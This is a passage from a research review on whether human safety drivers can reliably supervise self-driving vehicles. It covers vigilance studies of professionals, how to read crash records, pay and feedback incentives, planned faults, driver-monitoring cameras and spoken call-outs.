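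The study also didn't measure whether operators caught the shuttles' mistakes. Outside the recorded sessions, shuttles reportedly went through red lights and ran over obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors. In at least some of these cases, the operator didn't step in. Without knowing how often operators did step in, nobody can say whether these were rare lapses in supervision or signs of a wider problem.

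### When the watcher is an expert

Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight senior Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, in another Wizard-of-Oz vehicle. Each assessor sat in the back, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead, while a professional drove from the front. The car simulated a Level 3 system for traffic jams, so the assessors were free to look away. The drives lasted 73 minutes on average, and the assessors described their thoughts aloud.

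Most kept watching anyway. They checked their mirrors while the system was on, and when an alert came they looked all around the car. One said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work". Across the group, they also took over 43 times without an alert, or once every 13 or 14 minutes, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up traffic.

The alerts often puzzled drivers. When nothing looked wrong, they searched for the cause and wondered what they had missed. This suggests how much harder a silent failure is, since a test driver has to find the problem without knowing there is one.

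The assessors show that experts can stay engaged for over an hour, but the conditions made this easy. They were talking, an experimenter sat next to them, an alert came about every seven minutes, and they only had to press a button to take over. One assessor attributed his alertness to his profession, and another admitted that the system tempted him not to look around. Ordinary drivers might give in to that temptation sooner, and so might an assessor after several months.

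Interviews cover those months better than any experiment. The Chinese test drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had learned to cope with faulty software. They also described bearing risks that others in the industry had passed down to them, and having few prospects in the job. A student who supervises a simulator for 40 minutes has no such experience with the machine or the employer.

That history could make drivers more attentive or less. A driver who knows the software's weaknesses knows where to look, but the rest of the route may then seem safe. Interviews can't show which effect is stronger, because drivers can't report errors they never noticed.

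### Reading the crash records

Could crash records show how well test drivers monitor? They cover real roads, real stakes and long hours, which is what the experiments lack. But a crash rate depends on the software as well as the person supervising it. In simplified form,

crashes per million miles = E × (1 − q) + B

where E is the number of software errors per million miles that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, q is the share of them that the driver catches, and B is the number of crashes that the driver couldn't have prevented or helped to cause.

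If B is zero, two fleets can have the same crash rate even when their drivers catch very different shares of the software's errors. In an invented example, one fleet's software makes 50 dangerous errors per million miles, and its drivers catch 90% of them. A second fleet's software makes 10, and its drivers catch half. Both fleets have five crashes per million miles.

A company's crash record can improve while its drivers become much worse at supervising, which can mislead the company about its progress. By the same calculation, if its software improves from 50 errors per million miles to 10 while its drivers go from catching 90% of them to catching 60%, crashes fall from five per million miles to four. This is the pattern to expect if drivers pay less attention as errors become rarer.

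Small crash counts add to the difficulty. If a fleet has five crashes in a million miles, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 crashes per million miles.

When Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee supervised each car from the front passenger seat, where they had no steering wheel or pedals. Crashes of these supervised cars in 2025 and 2026 are evidence of how well the software and the employee performed together. A high crash rate could mean that the software made many mistakes, that the employees missed them, or that the employees saw them but couldn't do enough from that seat. A low rate would be just as hard to interpret, because good software can make up for poor supervision.

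Comparing supervised cars with unsupervised ones could help, but only if they run the same software on the same streets. Companies tend to remove the supervisor first where the software does best, which leaves the supervised cars with the harder driving. The supervised cars could then have more crashes even if every supervisor did an excellent job.

Simulations like Waymo's count some of the dangerous errors that drivers caught. To estimate q, a company would also need to count the ones they missed. It could find many of these by having someone search recordings of every drive for errors the driver never responded to, including those that did no harm because the road happened to be empty.

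## Do expertise and training protect people who monitor for a living?

Experienced monitors usually miss less than novices, but they can still slow down over a long watch. When air traffic controllers and students did the same two-hour radar task, the controllers did better throughout, but both groups slowed by a similar amount towards the end. Some other professionals show no decline, probably because their work lets them set their own pace.

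A company that wants expert test drivers can select them, train them or keep them in the job for years, and each of these could have a different effect.

| | What it could improve | What it may not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting people who concentrate well | How often attention lapses | Decline over a long watch, even among the best candidates |
| Training in recognising hazards | How soon a driver sees that something is wrong | Moments when the driver isn't looking or thinking about the road |
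| Training in taking over | How quickly and smoothly the driver acts | Failures the driver never notices |
| Long experience with one reliable system | Knowing where the system tends to go wrong | Growing trust, which may lead the driver to check less |

Studies of working professionals rarely separate the effects of selection, training and experience. Air traffic controllers have passed selection, completed training and spent years at a screen, and any of these could explain why they outperform students.

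### Controllers and students at the same screen

In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring*, Thackray and Touchstone (1982) tested 16 American controllers who worked as instructors and averaged more than ten years of field experience. The controllers watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours and pressed a button when an aircraft's displayed altitude went outside set limits. This happened every three minutes on average, and each out-of-limits altitude stayed on screen for up to a minute. The researchers compared the controllers with 16 students who had done the same task in an earlier study.

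The controllers missed 2 of 640 errors, while the students missed between 13 and 23. The controllers also responded faster throughout, but both groups slowed by roughly the same amount in the last half-hour. In earlier work with the same task, such slowing came from occasional very long delays, which suggests lapses of attention.

Expertise thus seems to have improved the controllers' performance without slowing its decline over time. But with only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in how fast the groups' performance declined. Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, did find such a difference in a drowning-detection task. Detection declined among lifeguards at every level of experience, but the more experienced ones performed better for longer.

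Controllers might do better at their real work than at a task they described as very monotonous. Pigeau et al. (1995), in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, studied military operators in Ontario whose job was to spot aircraft entering Canadian airspace. They found that operators can take longer to detect aircraft as a watch goes on, but the effect is weaker than in laboratories. Operators on the midnight shift were especially vulnerable, so experience did not cancel out the effect of the time of day. A later review of real-world studies counts what appears to be the same experiment as showing no decline, which is a more reassuring conclusion than Pigeau et al. reached.

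### A trial built around a decline that never came

In English breast screening, two experts read each woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch in the same order. If experts' attention fades, the women at the end of the batch get two tired readers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested having the second reader work through the batch backwards, so that each woman would be more likely to have at least one fresh reader.

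The trial randomly assigned about 37,700 batches, covering 1.19 million women, to be read in opposite orders or in the same order. The 360 readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

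Readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, so the remedy had no decline in detection to correct. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for most of the decline usually seen in laboratory studies to appear.

Readers may have missed more cancers late in a session without anyone knowing. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked for this in their 2024 analysis of the same data by also counting cancers that came to light within three years of screening. The proportion of cancers that readers caught still did not change with time on task.

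These readers were experts who each had to read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test. But the trial had no novices, so it can't show that expertise prevented a decline. The 2024 paper cites evidence that experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second whether an image contains something abnormal, so they may have lost little accuracy by searching each image more briefly late in a session. An experienced test driver might similarly sense at a glance that a vehicle is approaching a junction wrongly, provided the driver glances at the right moment.

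### Baggage screeners and the differences between them

Airport screeners work faster than mammogram readers and under more pressure. The airport study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), followed 41 screeners for four months as they examined about 437,000 images of real cabin baggage. The screening system inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into some images, then told screeners whether they had caught them. Screeners on longer sessions caught as many of these fake threats as colleagues who worked the usual 20 minutes.

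The 22 screeners on longer sessions could continue for up to an hour. Their hit rate held steady when they examined images at a low or average pace, but at a high pace it fell over time and they also sped up. Buser and colleagues cite a similar result by Meuter and Lacherez, who found that when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

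Most screeners in the four-month study were rarely that busy and could stop when they felt tired, so the study provides little evidence about people who have to keep going. *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) analysed a laboratory task in which certified screeners worked for four hours or 1,000 images. Later in the task, they caught fewer threats but also raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity stayed the same, while their response criterion became stricter. They also spent less of their time actively searching each image. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, by contrast, screeners' performance did not fall over an hour of simulated work, with or without breaks.

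The four-month study also provides the best argument for choosing monitors carefully. Differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in whether they caught a fake threat. Time on task, workload, time of day and the passing months together explained less than 2%. If test drivers differ as much, who is chosen could matter more than small changes to their schedule.

To benefit from this, an employer would have to identify good monitors before hiring them. The screeners' differences may partly reflect skill at recognising objects in X-rays. Working memory is a plausible thing to test, since people with more of it stay focused better on demanding tasks, and it also predicted who avoided a collision in the takeover study described earlier. But the controllers' results suggest that even well-chosen people will slow down if the watch is long enough.

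### Why do some professionals not decline?

Rare signals are one obvious cause of poor monitoring, but they can't explain the differences between these professions.

| Task | Average time between signals | Who sets the pace | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | About 2.3 hours | Mostly the reader | No fall in cancers found, fewer false alarms |
| Baggage screening, long sessions | About 6 minutes between fake threats | The screener, within a 20-second limit per image | Fewer threats caught only at a high workload |
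| Simulated radar | 3 minutes | The display | Slower detection after 90 minutes |

Cancers were by far the rarest of these signals, yet the mammogram readers' detection held up. *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, lists brief, faint, simple and improbable signals among the conditions that produce the steepest decline. A tumour may be faint, but unlike the signals in the other tasks, it remains on the image if the reader's attention lapses.

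Readers also set their own pace. The baggage results suggest that this matters, because screeners' detection suffered when they had to work fast.

Mammogram readers and baggage screeners also search actively and decide on every image, even when there is nothing to find. Someone watching a radar screen may go several minutes without deciding anything. Their attention probably drifts more easily as a result, although none of these studies varied active search separately from pace.

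A test driver is closer to the radar watcher, because traffic sets the pace and good software leaves the driver few decisions to make.

### Pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts

Professionals whose performance doesn't decline may still monitor badly. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) observed 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. While a colleague flew, each pilot had to monitor the aircraft and call out as it neared each assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made them all.

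The pilots were no more likely to miss the last callout than the first, but each spell of monitoring lasted only about 16 minutes. Other duties were a major cause of misses. The pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring and 42% when they were also talking or operating equipment. A test driver who has to log a software fault while the vehicle keeps driving could face the same problem.

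When the researchers asked the monitoring pilots what they were thinking about, 36% of the time it was something unrelated to the flight. The pilots' minds wandered at least as often at the start of a spell of monitoring as later. Casner and Schooler suggest that laboratory volunteers have to learn how seldom a task needs their attention, whereas experienced pilots already know and can let their minds wander from the start. If so, steady performance across a shift could mean that experience had already reduced vigilance before the shift began. The Swedish shuttle operators, who skipped about as many required looks in their first hour as in their last, also fit this pattern.

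Experienced pilots can make good use of the attention that automation frees. In an earlier experiment, Casner and Schooler (*Thoughts in flight*, 2014) asked 18 pilots about their thoughts as they flew a simulated approach to New York. Pilots were thinking ahead about the flight in 56% of reports with more automation, compared with 29% with less. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of reports when the flight was going to plan and 7% when the pilot was failing to meet an altitude or speed target.

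The 2015 study offers slight evidence that people may be able to learn to confine their daydreams to safe moments. As the aircraft neared the airport, 84% of the monitoring pilots' unrelated thoughts came when no callout was pending. But 81 of the 110 questions in that phase (74%) also came at such times, so the pilots' timing was only a little better than chance.

The experiment didn't compare selection methods or training courses, and the paper leaves open whether people can be selected or taught to manage mind wandering. *Mission Impossible?*, UC Santa Barbara's press release about the study, therefore goes well beyond the evidence when it says that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers work, however carefully they are selected or trained.

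### What does training for takeovers improve?

Calvert and colleagues report that Ebnali's team divides the aims of training for automated vehicles into three groups: procedures such as steering and braking, higher-level skills such as scanning for hazards, and attitudes such as trust and overconfidence. The evidence is best for training in procedures.

The meta-analysis of takeover times showed that practice makes people take over faster. Training also improved how well non-professional drivers recovered manual control in simulator experiments by Payre, according to *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*.

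There is much less evidence that training helps people detect a failure that comes with no alert. In the Swedish test-track experiments, drivers who had taken a half-hour class hit the obstacle almost as often (27%) as those who had only read a two-page manual (31%). The groups were small and differed in other ways, so the class may still have helped somewhat.

Practising with alerts could even prepare drivers poorly for silent failures, because they learn what to do after an alarm but not how to notice a failure without one. To practise detection, drivers need examples of the software going wrong without warning, including some that look almost normal. The deliberate faults that the industry code recommends on closed courses could provide these examples, as long as drivers can't guess when the next one will come.

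Drivers may also need to repeat this training. Casner (2014), in *Retention of Manual Flying Skills*, describes earlier research in which pilots' well-learned hand skills survived four months without practice, but their mental skills, including recognising abnormal situations, deteriorated significantly. Test drivers get plenty of practice at steering and see traffic every day, but when the software rarely fails, they get little practice at recognising its failures.

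### Are professional drivers better supervisors?

Years of professional driving help with reading traffic, but they don't automatically prepare someone to supervise software. Calvert and colleagues describe a simulator study of 25 professional bus drivers that led Brookhuis and de Waard, who conducted it, to argue that an ordinary licence shouldn't cover automated vehicles without thorough preparation.

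The studies of truck drivers and Dutch driving assessors were more encouraging, but neither compared professionals with ordinary drivers.

Goncalves, in *Different Drivers, Different Signals*, reports that the eye movements associated with fatigue and distraction differ significantly between regular drivers and those with emergency response training, such as police and ambulance crews. Signs of elevated risk in the general population don't always mean that these trained drivers are performing worse, so a monitoring camera calibrated on ordinary motorists might give a test driver needless warnings. A company should check its camera's readings against how its own drivers perform, rather than assume that trained drivers are immune to fatigue.

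### Does experience make people check less?

The argument against relying on experience is that every uneventful hour gives a driver more evidence that the system works, and so good reason to trust it more. If people check less as they trust more, a test driver who has supervised the system for 1,000 hours could become less attentive than a newcomer.

Some evidence supports this. Tesla drivers looked away from the road more over their first month with Autopilot. Reaction times in California also lengthened slightly as companies' mileage grew, though the reasons are unclear. The pilots' early mind wandering is consistent with this too.

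Several results suggest that trust in automation is only part of the problem. Thackray and Touchstone told half of their controllers that a computer would normally correct altitude errors and that they needed to step in only if it didn't. These controllers took longer to spot errors than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was a weak test of complacency because it had only eight people in each group and one two-hour session, and complacency may take months to develop.

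When the pilots were monitoring, their minds wandered about as much while a colleague flew by hand as while the automation was flying. Under the highest level of automation, they reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time as the monitoring pilot but only 21% as the pilot in charge of flying, even though they were mostly watching the same automation in both roles. Being responsible for the flight seems to have mattered more than how much they trusted the automation.

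Months of experience don't necessarily reduce detection. Over the four-month study of baggage screeners, the hit rate rose among those on longer sessions and didn't change significantly among the others. However, the screeners saw a fake threat about every six minutes, whereas a test driver with mature software seldom has a problem to catch.

How well a driver notices failures may therefore depend on how many they have seen recently, rather than on how long they have been in the job. Someone who supervised an early version of the system has learned what its mistakes look like, but also that the newer version makes fewer of them. A recent recruit may have seen hardly any mistakes. An employer couldn't predict from years of service alone which of the two will notice the next one.

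### What would settle the question?

In a decisive study, researchers would safely plant silent errors in test vehicles without warning the drivers, then measure what share the drivers caught, how soon they acted after each error became visible, and how well they controlled the vehicle. The researchers would randomly assign new test drivers to practise either spotting errors or only taking over, then follow them for months. They would also test applicants' attention before hiring but not use the scores to choose among them, since hiring only high scorers would make it hard to see whether the scores predict anything.

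To separate the effects of driving experience from those of experience with the system, a study would need three groups: professional drivers new to the vehicle, ordinary motorists new to it, and test drivers who have supervised it for months. Each group would have to face the same errors, early and late in a shift.

Such a study would be large. Suppose one kind of training leads drivers to catch 90% of planted errors and another 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of errors needed in each group is about

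n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

With one planted error per driver, the study would need nearly 200 drivers in each group. Planting one error a month for six months would reduce this to about 33, or somewhat more because the same driver's results tend to be alike. Planting errors every day would reduce the number further, but drivers would soon learn to expect them, and the study would no longer measure how people supervise a system that rarely fails.

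## Do pay, feedback and accountability keep people attentive?

Rewarding people for each correct response makes them more attentive in short laboratory tasks, and some rewards also slow the decline in attention over time. A test driver's wage, by contrast, covers the whole shift, so a driver who daydreams for an hour usually earns as much as one who watches the road.

Higher wages could still help by attracting better applicants and giving drivers more to lose if a supervisor catches them on a phone. But they don't increase what drivers gain by watching during any particular minute. A reward for detecting errors would increase it. Researchers can offer one because they know when every signal appears, but a company usually doesn't know which errors its drivers missed.

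Rewards can raise performance throughout a watch, slow its decline, or do both. If a reward raises detection from 80% to 90% at the start and from 70% to 80% at the end, people catch more errors, but detection still falls by ten percentage points over the watch. That improvement would not justify letting drivers go longer without a break.

### Small, frequent rewards

*Not all benefits are equal* (Chidharom, Vogel and Rosenberg, 2026) reports a 35-minute experiment in which 30 people had to press a key for most of the characters they saw and hold back for one in ten. The stakes changed every 20 trials. People could earn 20 cents for holding back correctly, lose 20 cents for pressing wrongly, or both.

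| What was at stake | Wrong presses when people should have held back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| A penalty for errors | 21.4% |
| A reward for success | 17.8% |
| Both | 14.8% |

People also responded about 20 milliseconds more slowly when money was at stake, so they may have avoided some errors by taking longer. The four conditions alternated throughout the task, and these averages show only that stakes raised overall performance.

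*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2014 experiment in which Michael Esterman's team also looked at the decline. One group got no reward, one could finish sooner by doing well, and two earned money for good performance. All the rewarded groups were more accurate and steadier than the unrewarded one, but performance declined in all four groups, at rates the researchers couldn't tell apart.

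### Something large to lose

Esterman and colleagues suspected that small rewards motivate people less as a task goes on because less money remains to be won. In 2016 they tested this by keeping the stake constant. Participants started with $18 and watched photographs dissolve into one another every 0.8 seconds. They pressed a key for city scenes and held back for mountains, which made up 10% of the pictures. In one version, each mistake on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, only a mistake on one specially marked mountain cost money, and it cost the whole $18. The researchers told participants that this mountain could appear at any time, but always showed it after ten minutes.

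The table gives the average change in sensitivity (d′) per minute over those ten minutes, for four groups of 17 or 18 people who each did the task twice.

| First task | Change per minute | Second task | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01* |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No reward | −0.11 | One large loss | −0.003* |
| One large loss | −0.03* | One large loss | +0.02* |

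*Not significantly different from no change.

The threat of a large loss removed the decline in all three groups that had already done the task once. Among people new to the task, one of the two groups got worse. Practice alone didn't remove the decline, since people who faced small losses the second time still got worse.

This looks promising for test drivers, who know their task well and have a great deal to lose in a crash. But Esterman's participants knew that the costly picture would appear within a session of about 12 minutes. In 2019, Waymo reported about one disengagement every 527 hours, an interval more than 2,600 times as long. The possibility of such a rare loss may not keep drivers as attentive. The sessions were also too short to show whether the effect would last for a shift.

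The size of frequent rewards matters too. In *Sleep deprivation increases the costs of attentional effort* (Massar, Lim and colleagues, 2019), 26 people pressed a button whenever a counter started running. They earned 1, 5 or 15 cents, depending on the run, for each response faster than their own unrewarded median. When the reward was higher, they responded faster, had fewer lapses and declined less steeply over each ten-minute run. For 1 cent, they performed about as well as unpaid people in another study. A 2016 experiment by the same team also found that people performed better for larger rewards.

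Participants did the task once after a night's sleep and once after a night without any. Higher rewards slowed the decline both times, but they only partly offset the effect of lost sleep. This is a reason to be careful with bonuses, because a tired driver might keep going to earn one instead of asking for a break.

Time off can also work as a reward. In the two experiments of *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention*, people whose performance helped determine when they could leave still slowed down, but less than others did. Rewards may even help after performance has fallen, though it is unclear for how long. *Shifts in attention during mental fatigue* (2016) reports that raising the reward restored people's performance although they still felt very tired. In the experiment by Reteig and colleagues, by contrast, a reward introduced partway through a watch helped only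 briefly.

### Why a bonus could fail

Offering cash did not improve students' reaction times in a 30-minute experiment reported in *Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives* (Robison, 2018). All 111 students had the goal of keeping their average reaction time below 300 milliseconds. For meeting it, one group would get $10, another could leave half an hour early, and the third got nothing extra. Average reaction times were 367 milliseconds for the cash group and 360 for each of the others, and all three groups slowed down at similar rates. Students offered the chance to leave early felt more motivated and alert than those offered cash, but they performed no better.

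The goal was probably too hard for the reward to matter. The students averaged 346 milliseconds in the first of five equal blocks. To bring that down to 300 overall, a typical student would have had to average

(5 × 300 − 346) / 4 ≈ 288 milliseconds

in the remaining four. Students saw their average after every block, so many must have realised early on that the $10 was out of reach. A fleet-wide bonus that only a few drivers can hope to win could fail in the same way.

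A bonus for catching serious errors has the opposite problem, because drivers would get the chance to earn it too rarely. At one serious error every 527 hours, a $1,000 bonus for each error caught would add about $1.90 an hour to a driver's average pay. Massar's participants, by contrast, had about 80 chances to earn something in ten minutes.

Some pay incentives could also make supervision worse. A bonus for every takeover would encourage unnecessary ones, and a bonus for a month without incidents would give drivers a reason not to report mistakes. Paying by the mile driven in autonomous mode would reward drivers for waiting to see whether the software corrects itself.

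### Does feedback work better than money?

Feedback helped in another of Robison's experiments. Students who saw their reaction time after every response, and their average after every block, were faster, had fewer lapses and reported less mind wandering than students who saw neither. But they slowed down over the half-hour at about the same rate. Robison's team later published an article on four such experiments. In UT Arlington's *UTA study* (2021), he called feedback "a very powerful motivator".

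Mackworth had found that feedback could reduce or remove the decline itself, and so did Joel Warm's team in 1974, as Robison notes. In Warm's experiment even false feedback worked, so feedback must do more than tell people how to improve. Warm's team thought it mainly increased their motivation. False feedback would be a dangerous way to motivate test drivers, though, because they might use it to judge how closely they need to watch. Even accurate feedback can slow people's responses, as one experiment found (*Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*).

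Goals that get progressively harder seem to keep people more attentive than feedback alone. Strayer and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting*, gave 80 students a half-hour task in which they pressed one of four keys to show where an X had appeared. Everyone saw their reaction time after each correct response. Half were told to be as quick as possible while staying accurate. The others were told to stay under 450 milliseconds in the first block, 400 in the second and 350 in the third. The students with these goals had fewer lapses and fewer unrelated thoughts, and several of the usual signs of decline were weaker or absent. Their pupils also widened more in response to the task, which suggests they were putting in more effort.

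It is hard to give test drivers the same kind of feedback. These students responded every few seconds and always knew how they had done, whereas a test driver who overlooks a harmless software error has the same uneventful drive as if there had been no error. A company could set goals for frequent tasks, such as checking the mirrors before a junction, and use recordings to tell drivers how well they did. That would reward looking in the right place, but a driver can look at an error and still not act on it.

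### Planned faults

Airport security makes up for the shortage of signals by adding fake threats, like those in the baggage study by Buser and colleagues. The fake threats make signals more frequent, give screeners feedback, and let the employer see what screeners miss. But every screener in that study saw fake threats, so it can't show how much worse the screeners would have done without them.

A company could do something similar by having its vehicles make small errors on purpose. If a driver meets one real error every 527 hours, adding one planned error to each six-hour shift would make errors about 89 times as frequent. If drivers adjust to how rare errors are, as laboratory observers do, they should become readier to act. For this to help with real errors, the planned ones would have to look like them and vary enough that drivers couldn't learn to spot only the planned ones.

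Planned faults would also let the company estimate how often its drivers miss faults, though only roughly for any one driver. A driver who caught all 20 planned faults in a month could still miss up to 14% of them in the long run, at 95% confidence. Estimates for a whole fleet would be much more precise.

A planned fault on a public road can endanger other road users, so the vehicle would need a backup system to correct the error if the driver didn't. If 100 drivers each got one fault per shift for 200 shifts a year, there would be 20,000 faults. If the drivers missed 5% of them, the backup would have to step in 1,000 times. If the backup failed once in 1,000 attempts, about one error a year that the company had deliberately caused would go uncorrected. A driver's reaction to a fault could also cause a collision, as the Waymo driver's reaction did in Mountain View.

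Serious faults therefore belong on a closed course, where the AVSC code already recommends them. On public roads, a company could use only errors that endanger nobody, such as missing a planned turn. These would show whether a driver is following what the vehicle does, but not how the driver would handle a dangerous swerve.

### Having to answer for mistakes

People may also watch more carefully if they expect to have to explain their performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Automation bias includes missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and following the aid's advice when better information contradicts it. Participants made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

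The result is relevant to test drivers because missing a problem that the aid didn't flag is much like missing a silent failure. What drivers are held accountable for also matters. If managers question every takeover but never ask whether it came too late, drivers learn that they are less likely to be blamed if they wait.

### The video that Uber rarely reviewed

Drivers are unlikely to feel accountable if nobody checks what they do. The NTSB found that Uber could review recordings of its test drivers but rarely did before the fatal crash in Tempe. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, so nobody else was in the car to notice a distracted driver. The NTSB attributed this weak oversight to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

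A little checking could have revealed a lot. On the night of the crash, the driver spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards the console. If a reviewer had looked at ten still images from random moments in that time, the chance of finding at least one with her eyes down would have been

1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 98%

and the reviewer could have expected to find three or four. One such image proves little, because drivers also have to look at the car's tablet, but three or four would be a good reason to watch the whole recording.

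Reviewing that trip afterwards could not have saved the pedestrian. Reviews can prevent a crash only if they catch the same behaviour on an earlier trip or if drivers behave better because they expect to be checked. If a driver watches television on ten trips and the company reviews a random tenth of all trips, it has about a 65% chance of reviewing at least one of the ten. Reviewing more trips raises that chance, and telling drivers about the reviews takes almost no effort.

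### Cameras that respond at once

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head can trigger an alarm during the drive. After the crash, according to the NTSB, Uber put a second person back in its cars and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

How well an alarm works depends on how long a driver can look away before it sounds. The Tempe driver glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. An alarm set to three seconds would have sounded for seven of those glances, while one set to seven seconds would not have sounded at all. A system that also adds up the time spent looking away would be harder to evade with short glances.

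Stricter settings bring more false alarms. Suppose a driver is distracted for 4 minutes of a 360-minute shift, and the camera system sounds an alarm in 95% of the distracted minutes and 2% of the others. The driver would get about four correct alarms and seven false ones. A driver who gets mostly false alarms has good reason to start ignoring them, or to learn how to avoid triggering them, as Tesla owners did with Autopilot's reminders.

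Reminders triggered by a camera also can't make drivers expect the software to fail. On the Swedish test track, reminders got drivers to look at the road, but more than a quarter still hit the obstacle.

Drivers will also care about who sees the alarms. If every alarm goes to a manager, tired drivers have a reason to hide their sleepiness, perhaps by wearing sunglasses or blaming the camera. But if no alarms do, nobody finds out about a driver who picks up a phone every day. A company could respond to signs of sleepiness with a break and no penalty, while still enforcing its phone ban.

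## Can talking through the drive keep a test driver engaged?

Talking can make a tired driver more alert, but the benefit may end when the talking stops. People who give a continuous commentary also respond to hazards more slowly. It is still unclear whether any kind of talk helps a test driver notice a silent failure.

Companies and researchers have tried several techniques:

| Technique | How it might help | How it might harm |
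|---|---|---|
| Running commentary: the driver describes hazards as they appear | Makes the driver search the road | Takes attention away from deciding what to do |
| Call-outs: the driver or a colleague announces a hazard or the vehicle's next move | Gives the driver a prediction to check | Can reassure the driver wrongly |
| Prompts: a voice asks the driver to watch the road or say what is there | Brings back attention that has drifted | The driver may come to wait for prompts |
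| Secondary tasks: trivia or small talk | Raises arousal | Competes with the road for attention |

Prediction is especially promising for catching silent failures, because a driver who has just said "slowing for the queue" has a reason to notice if the bus doesn't slow.

Speaking takes time, though. At 150 words a minute, a six-word call-out lasts 2.4 seconds, in which a vehicle at 40 mph travels about 43 metres. Drivers can brake mid-sentence, but they may be slower to decide to brake while choosing their words.

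### Learning commentary and giving one

Police forces have long believed that describing hazards aloud makes people better at spotting them. Crundall, Andrews and colleagues (2010) found that training learner drivers to do this improved their responses to simulated hazards (*Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator*).

Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, got a very different result when people spoke during the test itself. People giving a commentary took significantly longer to respond to hazards than an untrained group who stayed silent. The researchers then tried a shorter commentary, in case the full version had demanded too much. Both versions made people slower and less accurate than staying silent did, and the shorter one was no better.

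These findings are compatible, because the studies that found benefits from training tested people when they were not giving a live commentary, so they could use what they had learned about hazards without having to put it into words. In another experiment, learners who produced their own commentaries gained nothing beyond what they got from an expert's, which also suggests that learning about hazards helps drivers more than talking does. The effects of that training faded considerably after a delay, so drivers would probably need refreshers.

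Saying a few words doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of training. In *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers*, Isler, Starkey and Williamson had people name hazards aloud while doing a second task, and training still helped. But they compared people with and without training and did not test whether speaking had a different effect from staying silent.

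The eye movements in Young's experiments suggest that the delay came after people looked at the hazard. Those who were speaking looked at it as soon as the silent group did, but they rested their eyes on each spot for less time. Commentary seems to have made them search more actively without helping them act on what they found. Test drivers have the same problem when they watch an error develop and don't intervene, as most of the drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track did.

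Young and colleagues caution that their results apply to average drivers. Advanced drivers often practise live commentary, and practice may reduce its drawbacks. The Dutch assessors who thought aloud for over an hour took over often, but nobody compared them with assessors who kept quiet. Commentary might also help a driver several hours into a shift more than a fresh volunteer, since a slightly late response is better than none. On present evidence, commentary is safest in training, where recruits can practise it over recorded drives, rather than as a constant duty on the road.

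### Call-outs from a second person

In a two-person crew, the driver can leave most of the talking to a colleague. Kodiak AI, an American developer of self-driving trucks, pairs each safety driver with a system operator who tells the driver the software's planned actions. GM (2018) described a display that let the second tester in its cars check whether the car had detected, for example, a pedestrian on a crosswalk.

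Advanced Fleet Management Consulting describes a truck crew who use scripted phrases, much as airline pilots do. The observer says "left corner pocket" when a vehicle is at the truck's left rear corner, and the driver checks the mirror and confirms it. If either of them is unhappy with what they see, they say "disengage" and the driver takes manual control. The driver has to look in order to confirm the call, but could ignore an ordinary remark. The mirror check could also help the driver choose a manoeuvre, because they would already know which lane is free.

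However, call-outs based on the software's display can mislead. In Tempe, a colleague who reported only that the car had detected something would have falsely reassured the driver, because the software never predicted that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. Announcing the planned manoeuvre, such as "staying at 40", is more useful because drivers can compare the plan with what they see on the road.

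These accounts describe how crews work but don't measure whether call-outs help. Simulator research offers some indirect support. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath in which the car displayed a symbol when it was uncertain, for example because the vehicle ahead was driving between two lanes. The car never issued a takeover request. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision than drivers without it.

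A symbol like this can't warn drivers about errors the software makes with high confidence. It can also lose its effect. Another team found that drivers start to ignore uncertainty warnings that come often and rarely require a response. Test drivers might also start to ignore a colleague who announces every routine lane change.

### Asking the driver to watch

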